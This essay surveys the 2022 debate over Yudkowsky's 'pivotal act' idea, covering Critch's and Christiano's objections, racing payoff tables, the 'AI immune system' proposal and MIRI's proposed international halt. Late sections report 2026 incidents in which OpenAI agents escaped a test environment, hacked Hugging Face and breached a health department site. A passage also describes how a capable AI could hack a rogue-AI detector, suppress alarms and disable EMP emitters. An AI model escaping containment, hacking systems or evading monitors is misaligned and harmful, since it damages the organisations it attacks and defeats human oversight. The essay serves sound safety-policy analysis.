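# Criticism of the pivotal act idea by Andrew Critch, Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers

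## What a pivotal act is and why Yudkowsky argued for one

In the debate over AI risk, a pivotal act is a single action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys humanity. Its proponents usually imagine carrying it out with a powerful AI of their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that humanity probably cannot survive without one. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Paul Christiano and several other researchers, who share much of Yudkowsky's worry, responded that the idea is mistaken or even harmful.

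Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. An aligned AI reliably does what its developers intend rather than pursuing other ends, and MIRI worries that nobody yet knows how to build one. Critch, an AI safety researcher, made his case in two 2022 essays, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* in April and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* in June. Christiano is an alignment researcher with ties to MIRI, which held a workshop on his research agenda in 2017. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is a long numbered list, and he warns that he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them.

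### The strict meaning and the common one

Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act is broader than the dispute over it suggests. It appears on the *Pivotal act* page of Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The page dates from 2015, and an earlier version also counted events that destroy the world as pivotal. Since a revision in November 2021, which Yudkowsky approved, the page has defined a pivotal act as any action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky marked the term as "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it, because researchers can nearly always find some strained way in which a favourite project might help.

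The page uses a card game to show which events count as pivotal. A dealer turns over cards until an ace comes up. Each ace is a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and it is red if it turns out well and black if it ends in disaster. A card that raises the share of red among the remaining aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but not pivotal. Curing cancer is not pivotal either, because the dealing goes on as before. A unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

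A pivotal act under this definition doesn't have to involve force or even a rival. The candidates on Arbital include preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, enhancing human intelligence well beyond its present range, and "uploading" people, which means running copies of their minds on computers. In one worked example, an AI of deliberately limited scope uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so a century of thought takes less than four days. The act counts as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail to solve the alignment problem, because the best strategy after it differs so much from the best strategy before.

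Critch's April essay has a much narrower target: the view that the best or only way to reduce the risk is for a team with a safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He wrote that he had heard this argument from dozens of people, and that at least a dozen of them were not joking. By June he had widened his definition of a pivotal act to any single, large act sufficient to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one, and he said the problem was the word "single".

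Raymond Arnold, who writes on the forum LessWrong as Raemon, noticed a different change in how the term was used. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, posted in June 2022, Arnold guessed that most people had picked up the phrase from context without reading the definition, and complained that they now applied it to anything that would delay AGI "for a few years or decades". A delay alone only postpones the danger. One participant replied that a six-year delay would be enough if somebody also had a plan that would succeed if humanity lasted six years. Another said that people who talked about delay usually had no such plan and seemed surprised to learn that they needed one.

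The plea had limited success. One reader stopped reading the Arbital page after a few paragraphs, objecting that it presented the vocabulary of perhaps half a dozen people as a whole field's, and decided to keep using the phrase as everyone else did. Jan Kulveit, another of the critics, suggested dropping the phrase. More than a year later Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, was still correcting readers who took it to mean using AGI to take over the world.

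How much each criticism covers depends on which meaning of "pivotal act" is used. Critch argues that planning to shut down one's rivals breeds fear and recklessness, which is an argument against force and hardly applies to a laboratory that hopes to make people smarter. Christiano and Kulveit object to the search for any single decisive act, so their criticism also covers the uploads. Peaceful acts would not entirely avoid the problem of rivals, though, because even if fifty fast-thinking researchers had solved alignment, someone would still have to decide what to do about the projects that had not.

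### The argument for needing one

In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity would first need a stable period in which to think without hurry. To reach that period, someone would have to end the "acute risk period", the time during which some actor could destroy humanity by building an unaligned AI. MIRI thought the most likely means was a technology developed with the help of an early AGI. It argued that the developers should therefore aim for a "minimal" aligned AGI, with only the capabilities this task requires, because every extra capability would make alignment harder. MIRI did not specify who the developers would be, and allowed for anyone from a small startup to a multinational collaboration.

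Yudkowsky published the best-known version of the argument on 5 June 2022 in "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He did not lay it out as a proof, but its parts fit together as follows.

1. Several groups will be able to build AGI within months or years of each other. In a dialogue that Ngo and Yudkowsky published in 2021, Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo, an AI researcher more hopeful about alignment, that in the best case only a very few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years. Critch accepts that other projects will follow the first.
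2. One unaligned AGI is enough for catastrophe. Critch agrees. Christiano agrees that humanity would lose control to a very powerful unaligned AI, but denies that a newcomer must always find room to become one: aligned AIs could already have used up the "free energy", his image for the unexploited opportunities on which an unaligned AI might grow explosively.
3. Persuasion and regulation will not stop all of these groups. The necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so restraint by the biggest developers only postpones the danger. Critch denies this premise. Christiano allows that someone who knew far more about government than he does might be entitled to Yudkowsky's confidence on this point, but does not think that Yudkowsky has that knowledge.
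4. No weak pivotal act exists, meaning one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. Critch agrees. Christiano and Kulveit deny that survival depends on finding an act that is pivotal by itself, weak or strong, since smaller contributions can add up.
5. Therefore the first group with an aligned AGI must use it to stop the rest. All three critics reject this conclusion.

The "must" is conditional, because Yudkowsky was describing what survival would take. He did not expect it to happen. Two months earlier, he had announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

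The least obvious of the four premises is that no weak pivotal act exists. Yudkowsky argues that if an act needed only ordinary human ability, people could perform it now. They cannot, because the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as those who would try to stop them. He concludes that the act has to rely on an AI that can work out what its operators could not, and that an AI that capable is dangerous unless its builders have aligned it. In his view, using a language model to improve public debate would be safe enough but would not prevent a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

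Critch quoted this passage and called it correct, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that if every sufficiently powerful act is unsafe for a single actor, no single actor should attempt one. The argument in the numbered list also assumes, without stating it, that the other developers stay opposed. If evidence or law changed their position, a much weaker intervention might be enough, so the premise about weak acts is only as strong as the premise that persuasion fails. Yudkowsky's remaining support is that nobody in the community had been able to name a weak pivotal act, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they had searched.

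In the 2021 dialogue, Ngo suggested an AI that makes progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be among the more dangerous things to ask for, because it would involve an AI writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. He thought a narrow engineering task, however drastic, would be safer. He allowed that an AI that only proved theorems might be different, and said he would drop everything else for that research if a proof alone could save the world, but he knew of no theorem that would. In "AGI Ruin", he added that humans could not rescue the idea by checking an AI's plan before acting on it, since a plan they fully understood would be too weak to help. Christiano considers that claim probably wrong, arguing that in almost every field of research it is much easier to check a result than to produce one.

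### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", or "melt" them. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train and run large AI models. He meant the example as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act would require. He called the act itself unrealistic because an AI carrying it out would have to cope with the whole complicated open world, which would make it needlessly hard to align.

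Yudkowsky did not endorse burning all GPUs, but he gave two reasons for using it as his example. He told Ngo that every act strong enough to matter lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will discuss as respectable options. He had another act in mind, easier to align but just as unacceptable, and did not name it. The GPU example let him convey the scale of such an act and still assure anyone who was outraged that he had no plan to do it. In a comment on Critch's June essay, he added that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, whereas proposals sound milder when the people making them leave the details vague.

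The example left Critch unsure whether Yudkowsky was advising AGI developers to plan on burning other people's chips, and he observed that the text "could certainly be read that way". Yudkowsky's denial was unlikely to reassure him, because it covered only the example, while the real proposal stayed private and was equally drastic. Yudkowsky also conceded that he did not see how any group would realistically get into a position to perform such an act, even if it had solved alignment.

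In the discussion under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a commenter pointed out that melting the existing GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones. Another participant thought that whoever melted them would probably have to replace the world's governments, or win them over, to keep society from collapsing. Sustaining that kind of enforcement requires what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one actor to overrule all others, including states. Christiano describes it as "overwhelming hard power" and notes that many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts depend on it. He argues that a laboratory that could restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. The strict definition matters here too, because enhancing human intelligence would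 not obviously require such power.

### What the critics grant

People on both sides of this dispute fear AI. Christiano opens his list with nineteen points on which he agrees with Yudkowsky. He writes that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this might happen in an abrupt coup that leaves little opportunity to resist. He thinks the world could go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, possibly months. He also thinks developers will probably be able to sell valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time.

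Christiano is also pessimistic about politics. He thinks AI systems that could cause a catastrophe might arrive before there is a strong consensus that they are dangerous, and that even a consensus might produce a useless response. In 2019 he put the odds that humanity would respond well to such a challenge at about even, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence. He considers "Don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy problem because it requires a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. He thinks success through ordinary policy would be historically unusual, but he still considers it much more likely than Yudkowsky considers humanity's survival by any means.

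MIRI has since moved towards the political route itself, deciding in 2023 to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, which would leave nobody with an aligned AGI to perform a pivotal act. They also judged that the release of ChatGPT had made serious regulation more conceivable, which softened the premise that persuasion must fail. MIRI had not, however, adopted the critics' picture of how AI would develop.

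MIRI still holds the premise about rival developers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write for MIRI that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They acknowledge that the political will for a worldwide halt does not yet exist. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares favour using any time gained to enhance human intelligence, one of the candidate pivotal acts on the old Arbital page, and leaving alignment to the enhanced people.

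## Critch's first objection: planning such an act does harm

Critch published *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* on 19 April 2022, almost seven weeks before Yudkowsky's list "AGI Ruin", so he was answering the argument he kept hearing in conversation. He said the argument's conclusion, a forcible shutdown of all other projects, does not follow from its premises. He also argued that accepting this conclusion will harm an institution years before it has an AGI to use.

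Critch defined force broadly, as any method that violates or threatens private property or the norms of public communication, so his objection also covers plans that involve no violence. A lab might hack into its competitors' systems and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots that wreck their hardware without directly hurting anyone. It might also generate media campaigns to get a competitor shut down legally, or demonstrate what it could do and then bargain.

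### What the intention does to a laboratory

Critch argues that the harm starts with hiring, because a lab that means to shut down its competitors needs staff who will share, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. He expects such people to struggle to collaborate in good faith with other institutions, which will then keep their distance. He also expects hostility to develop within the lab. A small group can sustain a feeling of "us against the world", but as it grows, members leave for other employers, new colleagues voice opinions that sound like an outsider's, and people begin to wonder who might betray the plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch writes that the chief executive has to worry that developers willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good will also violate their employer's, and leave with the AGI on a thumb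 drive.

Another harm comes later, if the team obtains a powerful technology. Its members would have spent years preparing to use it, and they would know that competitors might shut them down or build defences if they waited. Critch thinks the pressure to "finally make a difference" would make it hard to stop them from doing something rash that increases the risk to humanity.

Critch presents these harms as predictions. He had no example of a lab that had tried the plan and collapsed, since by his own account OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not hold the view. The harms also depend on who knows about the plan. If only a few executives knew, they could hire normally but would have more to fear from a leak.

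Rob B, a commenter on the June essay, thought Critch's campaign against the idea would itself cause harm. People who believe a pivotal act is necessary already hesitate to say so, and a norm of treating them as villains would silence more of them. If an act turned out to be necessary, a lab would then improvise it at the last minute instead of drawing on decades of open analysis. Rob B argued that even someone who put the chance of needing one at only 10 per cent should want to keep the subject respectable. Another participant, who put the chance that such an act would be the solution at 2 to 5 per cent, replied that gentler proposals were the ones stigmatised on LessWrong.

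Rob B's point answers the worry about rashness well, because people who have examined a plan in public are less likely to botch it. But it doesn't address the distrust, which publicity might make worse. Critch wanted people to stop joking that a lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, because outsiders might not realise that the speaker was exaggerating.

### Racing between two laboratories

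The remaining harms concern other labs. Critch argues that a plan to shut everyone down creates a winner-takes-all contest, in which each lab races to keep some control over the future and to apply its own theory of how alignment should work. Departing staff will spread word of the plan, which will frighten rivals into taking more risks. Rivals may even fear for their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong and injure them.

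An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two equally capable labs each choose whether to develop AGI cautiously or fast. Each values a catastrophe at 0, its own victory at 1, and its rival's victory at *v*. If both are cautious, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and if they avoid it, each has even odds of winning. If only one goes fast, the risk is 30 per cent, and if they avoid catastrophe, the fast lab wins 80 per cent of the time. If both go fast, the risk is 40 per cent, and the odds of winning are again even if they avoid catastrophe.

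| Lab's own choice | Rival's choice | Expected value to the lab | If *v* = 0 | If *v* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Fast | Cautious | 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Cautious | Fast | 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.8*v*) | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Fast | Fast | 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) | 0.30 | 0.54 |

When *v* is 0, a lab considers losing to its rival as bad as a catastrophe. Going fast is then better whatever the rival does. A fast lab gets 0.56 if the rival is cautious and 0.30 if the rival is fast, while a cautious lab gets 0.45 and 0.14. Both labs therefore go fast and get 0.30 each, though they would get 0.45 each if both were cautious. When *v* is 0.8, caution is better whatever the rival does, because the labs mind losing less, even though the technology is just as dangerous. When *v* is between about 0.35 and 0.62, each lab does best by copying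 the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

A lab will value a rival's victory less if it expects the rival to destroy the lab's hardware after winning. In the example, lowering *v* from 0.8 to 0.3 makes speed the better choice in every case. One frightened lab can also start a race alone. If the first lab puts *v* at 0.2 and the second at 0.5, the first will go fast regardless of what the second does. The second would have stayed cautious if the first had, but now does slightly better by going fast too.

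Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the labs' speed does not show that speed is in their interest. She compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. In the two-lab example, racing is this kind of mistake when *v* is 0.8, and someone could talk the labs out of it. When *v* is 0, racing is not a mistake, at least from a selfish point of view. If Critch is right, planning a forcible shutdown risks turning the first situation into the second.

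The plan's effect depends on the starting value of *v*. If commercial rivalry has already pushed *v* close to 0, the labs will race anyway and the plan adds little. Critch's objection is strongest in the middle range, where labs could still trust each other enough to hold back.

### Alexander's conditional norm

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act was probably a bad idea. But he proposed a norm under which a good actor who happens to become able to destroy all competing projects should do so. He reasoned that a lab in that position would know that AGI had arrived, that other labs were probably close behind, that progress had been fast, and that regulation had been too weak to stop it and so probably wouldn't stop the next lab.

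He did not think this norm would speed up a race, because people who want to seize power can do so regardless of it. The norm affects only those who care about humanity's future, and they should be about equally happy whichever of them gets there first. In the two-lab example, that means a *v* close to 1. If *v* is exactly 1, the value of caution is 0.90 and the value of speed is 0.70 when the other lab is cautious. When the other lab is fast, the values are 0.70 and 0.60, so two such labs have no reason to race.

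The arithmetic supports Alexander only if the labs trust each other unusually well. With these numbers, a lab will stay cautious regardless of what its rival does only if its *v* is above about 0.62. Good intentions on both sides may not be enough, because a well-meaning lab that believes its rival's approach to alignment will fail has good reason to fear that rival winning. Alexander admitted that "good" and "bad" were very simplistic terms but doubted that adding moral complexity would change the calculation. It could change it considerably, because each lab has to judge whether the other is good, and one lab's distrust can be enough to start a race.

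To a rival, the norm also looks much the same as a plan. The expectation that the winner will shut everyone else down lowers *v*, and a lab that sincerely follows Alexander's norm will shut down its rivals just as surely as a lab founded for that purpose. The norm does avoid some of the harms inside the lab, because a lab that has never recruited for a pivotal act need not be staffed by people who want to perform one.

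Alexander took the danger of acting too early more seriously. He agreed that a team might act before it was sure its AI was aligned, but saw this as an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, in which the team compares the risk of acting now with the risk that someone else builds an unaligned AI while it waits. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to err consistently in one direction. Critch's points about hiring and pressure are one reason. Another is that the most optimistic team acts first, so even if teams' errors in estimating the safety of their own AIs average out to zero, the first to act will tend to be one that has overestimated.

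The lab might also have more time than Alexander infers from its position. One commenter pointed out that an AI might be able to destroy competing projects just by spending a month finding bugs in widely used software and building a successor to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. That ability would be frightening, but it would not show that AI was about to become unstoppable.

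### Whether an aligned AGI would correct the laboratory

Another commenter, who raised the point under both of Critch's essays, thought a lab's attitude to pivotal acts hardly mattered. Suppose a lab has an aligned AGI. If the AGI acts on its own judgement, it will perform a pivotal act if that is the best option and choose something more gradual if it isn't. If the AGI only takes instructions, the lab will presumably ask it what to do. The AGI would then persuade the lab to carry out a good act or drop a bad one, whatever the lab had previously thought. The commenter concluded that, since everyone can foresee this, the lab's earlier opinions should not affect the race either.

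The reply partly answers the worry about rashness, because an aligned AGI might well restrain a team that was about to do something stupid, provided that the team asked and listened. It does not answer most of the other harms, because the lab has to hire people, keep them and work with other institutions for years before it has an AGI to consult. The commenter also starts from a lab that already has an aligned AGI, which ignores the main harm of racing, that labs in a hurry are less likely to end up with one. In the two-lab example, the race raises the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 40 per cent before anyone can ask an AGI for advice.

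The remaining claim is that rivals will foresee the correction and stay calm. To do so, they would have to believe that the winner's AGI will be aligned, that it will share their aims, and that the winner will follow its advice. Labs that believed all this would already have a high *v* and little reason to race. The argument could even increase their fear, because if any lab's AGI might persuade it to shut down the others, no lab can reassure its rivals by promising not to.

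Someone else in the discussion objected that the world might change course before any lab had an AGI, for instance by preventing everyone from building one until researchers had solved alignment. The commenter conceded that this was possible but thought a Manhattan Project to solve alignment was much more likely.

### The alleged fallacy

These harms might be worth accepting if the act saved the world. Rob B distinguished choices that are less likely to *cause* a bad outcome from choices that are less likely to be *followed* by one. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the risk that a test would do harm, but the shortage of tests did far more harm.

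The two-lab example has so far ended when one lab wins, which leaves out the later projects that a pivotal act is meant to stop. Suppose that plans for an act drive both labs to go fast, and that the winner is certain to carry it out. Humanity has a 60 per cent chance of surviving. Now suppose that nobody plans an act and both labs are cautious. Humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first AGI, but still has to survive all the later ones. If the later ones together have more than a one-in-three chance of causing catastrophe, the overall chance of survival drops below 60 per cent, and the race followed by the act would have been the better bet. Alexander's norm, if it worked, would combine the 90 per cent chance of surviving the first AGI with an act to stop later projects, which is a large part of its appeal.

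Critch agrees that someone has to stop the later projects, so his case cannot rest on distrust and racing alone. It also requires that someone other than the winning lab stop them. His opponents warn of what will happen if "the group allows" other projects to continue. Critch thinks "the group" is a mistake and would say "the world allows" instead. Governments and other institutions can also stop a project, so the winning lab does not necessarily have to act.

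Critch also describes how a company might get outsiders to help bring in regulation. Long before it has AGI, it will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to "neutral-but-influential outsiders" who had not believed that such things were possible or worrying. Critch expects technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure, and does not want to leave everything to governments. But he objects to his opponents' assumption that one company has to do all the work and make all the judgements.

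One commenter on the April essay replied that this was pessimism, not a fallacy. The commenter wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which most organisations do not share their fear of AGI. Telling these people that the United Nations should shut down dangerous projects does not help, the commenter argued, if they cannot make the United Nations care. The commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action does harm, and added that urging it on labs that one has little influence over might be the worst of both worlds, since the talk does damage and nobody acts on it.

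Both of them have a point. The argument as Critch reports it has a gap, but anyone who believes that persuasion will fail can close it by stating that belief, as Yudkowsky did in June. The remaining disagreement is about whether evidence can get institutions to act in time, and Critch offered little to settle it. He wrote that there were many viable options for regulating AI, and a reader who hoped he was right asked him to spell them out.

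Another commenter suggested a compromise, which Critch welcomed. In this view, any realistic strategy needs both technical and political ability, and a group with less of one needs more of the other. A shock such as the COVID-19 pandemic can change political leaders' priorities without making them wiser, and people who have prepared proposals and contacts can then use the opening. A demonstration therefore helps most when somebody has a policy ready. Demonstrating a capability impressive enough to alarm a regulator may also encourage competitors to build the same thing, a risk Critch does not discuss.

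Events in 2026 offer a partial test of whether alarming capabilities move outsiders, though the author, not Critch, is applying them to his argument. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. By September Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry, citing recent warnings about existential risk (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). In November California sued OpenAI as a public nuisance and asked a court to order changes to its practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website (ABC News, 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*). Officials responded within months, which favours Critch. However, these were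 accidents rather than deliberate demonstrations, and Critch's proposal relies on companies volunteering such evidence, whereas OpenAI did not reveal the Australian breach, which happened in June, until September (The Straits Times, 2026, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*). The responses so far would also not stop other developers from building AGI, which is what Yudkowsky's argument requires. OpenAI itself complained that California's lawsuit had singled it out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026).

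## Critch's alternative: a change made by many institutions

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch accepted the idea that humanity should develop ways to shut down or destroy AI hardware in case an AGI leaks onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. He called this Idea A, for "alright". He objected to Idea B, for "bad", which is that AGI developers should plan to build the weapons for this themselves.

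He had in mind a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse (EMP) weapon, which disables electronics with a burst of energy. He preferred this to explosives or brainwashing campaigns, which would do far more damage to everything else. He thought this preference was the main reason well-meaning people arrived at Idea A and then Idea B.

Critch argued that Idea B would cause fear and racing among rival labs, and that the act itself would be dangerous. An AGI that attacks other people's property, or merely recommends doing so, might be deceiving its developers or be misaligned in ways they do not understand. A government agency whose own engineers had built the EMP devices would avoid that risk. The commenter who doubted that anyone could make the United Nations care objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan.

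### Outcomes and processes

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch tried to describe how humanity as a whole might do it. A pivotal outcome is a state of the world that is safe enough, however people reach it. Critch's example was an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure. The immune system would also include a network of EMP emitters that would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents.

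It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each did part of the work, such as designing the emitters, building them or installing them in their own territory. The equipment could be identical in both cases, but a pivotal process requires more institutions to agree, so more of them can refuse.

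Critch thought a process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once. If the first country's emitters shut down a hospital by mistake, for example, the second country could correct the fault before installing its own. He also thought a process would be easier. He admitted that reaching an outcome through many actors is usually harder, but argued that a lab trying to change the whole world alone will alarm everyone else and have to recruit people who think like "villains", a term he borrowed from the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

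Critch wrote that such a process would involve solving "a ton of coordination problems", and he did not predict that humanity would succeed. He asked readers to assume, without claiming it himself, that the immune system would be enough to make humanity safe, so that he could concentrate on how the system might come about.

Critch could agree with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists and still defend his own proposal, because the process he proposes would not have to get its power from an AGI. States already have courts, police and armies, so a group of states that wanted to stop AGI projects might not need an AGI to do it. But states have not agreed to do this, and Critch's proposal depends on their agreeing in time.

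### Who would run the immune system

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system sounded mild only because Critch had left out how it would work. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software so that nobody could hack it, even through physical flaws in the chips. He also asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He wanted to know whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was any less scary until Critch was less vague.

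Another participant thought Yudkowsky was making too much of flaws in chips. Yudkowsky had mentioned Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells. The participant pointed out that the attacker has to know the exact hardware and software and run code on the target without interruption for minutes to days. Engineers can already build devices that resist such attacks, with unchangeable code, very few outside connections, and several computers that check one another.

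That might protect the emitters, but the system that triggers them would be much harder to protect. Another participant argued that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to process large amounts of data from untrusted machines, and that its operators would constantly be updating it. A capable AI could probably hack such a system, suppress the alarm, and then disable the emitters or move to shielded computers. The first commenter worried that a non-nuclear EMP device might still need a conventional explosive. In that case, the emitter would be more or less a missile. A false alarm would launch it, and an American system might have to fire at a suspected AI in China or Russia.

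The finished system has these problems whether one institution built it or fifty. Spreading the work across institutions does affect the coercion, but more in one half of Critch's example than in the other.

Making computers more secure takes little coercion, because most owners want their machines to be harder to hack. Some of this is already happening in the piecemeal way Critch described. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations an AI with exceptional hacking ability to secure their own software. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the project as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. The British government is promoting a bill that would tighten security rules for energy, water, health services and data centres.

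Shutting down a rogue AI is different, because whoever owns the hardware may disagree that the AI is rogue, or may keep quiet about it. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet, but OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of July. An immune system that relied on companies to report their own accidents would have missed the escape for about two months, so monitoring would have to be compulsory.

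A government that installs emitters in its own territory would coerce its own companies under its own laws, much as it does when it closes an unsafe factory. In a democracy, the companies could go to court and voters could remove the government. A private lab that burned chips in other countries would have no such authority and would be accountable to nobody. If every relevant government joined, the plan would not require a world dictatorship.

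Some governments might not join. If 20 countries could host a dangerous AGI project and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of taking part, the chance that all of them would take part is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If any stayed out, the members would have to tolerate the gap or put pressure on those countries. They could start with trade sanctions or cut off the supply of chips, and the gap would matter less if the countries outside already had few chips. But if such measures failed, the members would face Yudkowsky's question about violence.

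### The cost of involving more people

Rob Bensinger, who had warned against making pivotal acts unmentionable, liked the idea of pivotal processes but thought people should also look for acts that were less destructive than melting all GPUs and easier to align. His example, like one of the acts on Arbital, relied on uploads. Thousands of fast-running copies of the best thinkers might be able to keep track of AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened.

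This would do far less damage than burning chips, but it would not satisfy Critch. A single organisation would still be watching all its rivals and deciding when to stop them, so the rivals would have much the same reason to be afraid.

Bensinger worried mainly that pivotal processes would be slow and complicated. He argued that having many steps and participants makes it harder to see which part of a plan is supposed to save the world and where it might fail. He also feared "design by committee". He expected that once some group worked out how to build AGI, an AGI would destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process was completed first. He also expected the most careful developers to be slower than the others even without extra hurdles. Adding hurdles might make a careful project less likely to *cause* a disaster, but it could make the world less safe if a careless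 project overtook the careful one.

However, adding participants does not always make a plan less reliable. Suppose an authority must decide whether to shut down a suspicious system, and it decides wrongly 10 per cent of the time, whether the system is dangerous or harmless. Now suppose three such authorities decide independently.

| Who has to approve a shutdown | Harmless system shut down | Dangerous system left running |
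|---|---|---|
| A single authority | 10% | 10% |
| All three authorities | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Bensinger's worry applies if all three have to agree, because that rule would leave more than a quarter of dangerous systems running. A majority vote does better than a single authority on both counts. But it would take longer, and it would lose most of its benefit if all three relied on the same detection software, because an AI that fooled the software would get past all of them.

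Bensinger also proposed a bargain. He thought that if humanity was saved, there was about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that a pivotal process would be what saved it, but he was happy to encourage people to take the idea seriously. In return, he wanted Critch and others to do the same for pivotal acts, even if they thought an act was just as unlikely to be the solution.

Hardly anyone will panic on hearing that a lab hopes for an international agreement, whereas a lab that studies how to disable its competitors gives them a reason to race. People outside the labs could do much of the analysis Bensinger wanted, which would avoid most of the harm Critch predicted. Critch's complaint about careless jokes would still apply to them, but serious analysis is easier than a joke to distinguish from a threat.

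### MIRI's proposed halt

Yudkowsky's complaint that Critch had no concrete proposal was fair in 2022, although Yudkowsky had not disclosed his own preferred act either. Since then, several organisations have proposed ways for many actors to restrain AI together, and the most detailed proposal comes from MIRI.

The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted for MIRI would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of AI training runs and track AI chips to check on one another. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The agreement has the main feature of a pivotal process, because many governments would each have to restrict the companies under their control. It would also require much less surveillance than the immune system, since large training runs need many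 specialised chips and inspectors could concentrate on those. Better algorithms would weaken this advantage by letting developers do more with fewer chips, so the agreement also has to cover research.

The Decoder reports that Yudkowsky's proposals for a halt have ranged from pausing training runs to authorising military strikes on rogue data centres. A halt enforced by such strikes would still involve the violence he had asked Critch about, but states would be responsible for it.

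Yudkowsky also seems to see little use now for a pivotal act by a lab. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. On that view, no lab would have an aligned AGI to carry out a pivotal act. This does not retract his 2022 argument, which was about what a group *with* an aligned AGI would have to do, but in practice he is now asking for something close to Critch's Idea A without Idea B.

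MIRI's proposal still has no governments to carry it out, and a pivotal outcome would also depend on how people used the time gained by a halt.

### Two proposals from November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". As the Prime Minister's Office explained in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Compact would have four aims:

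- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

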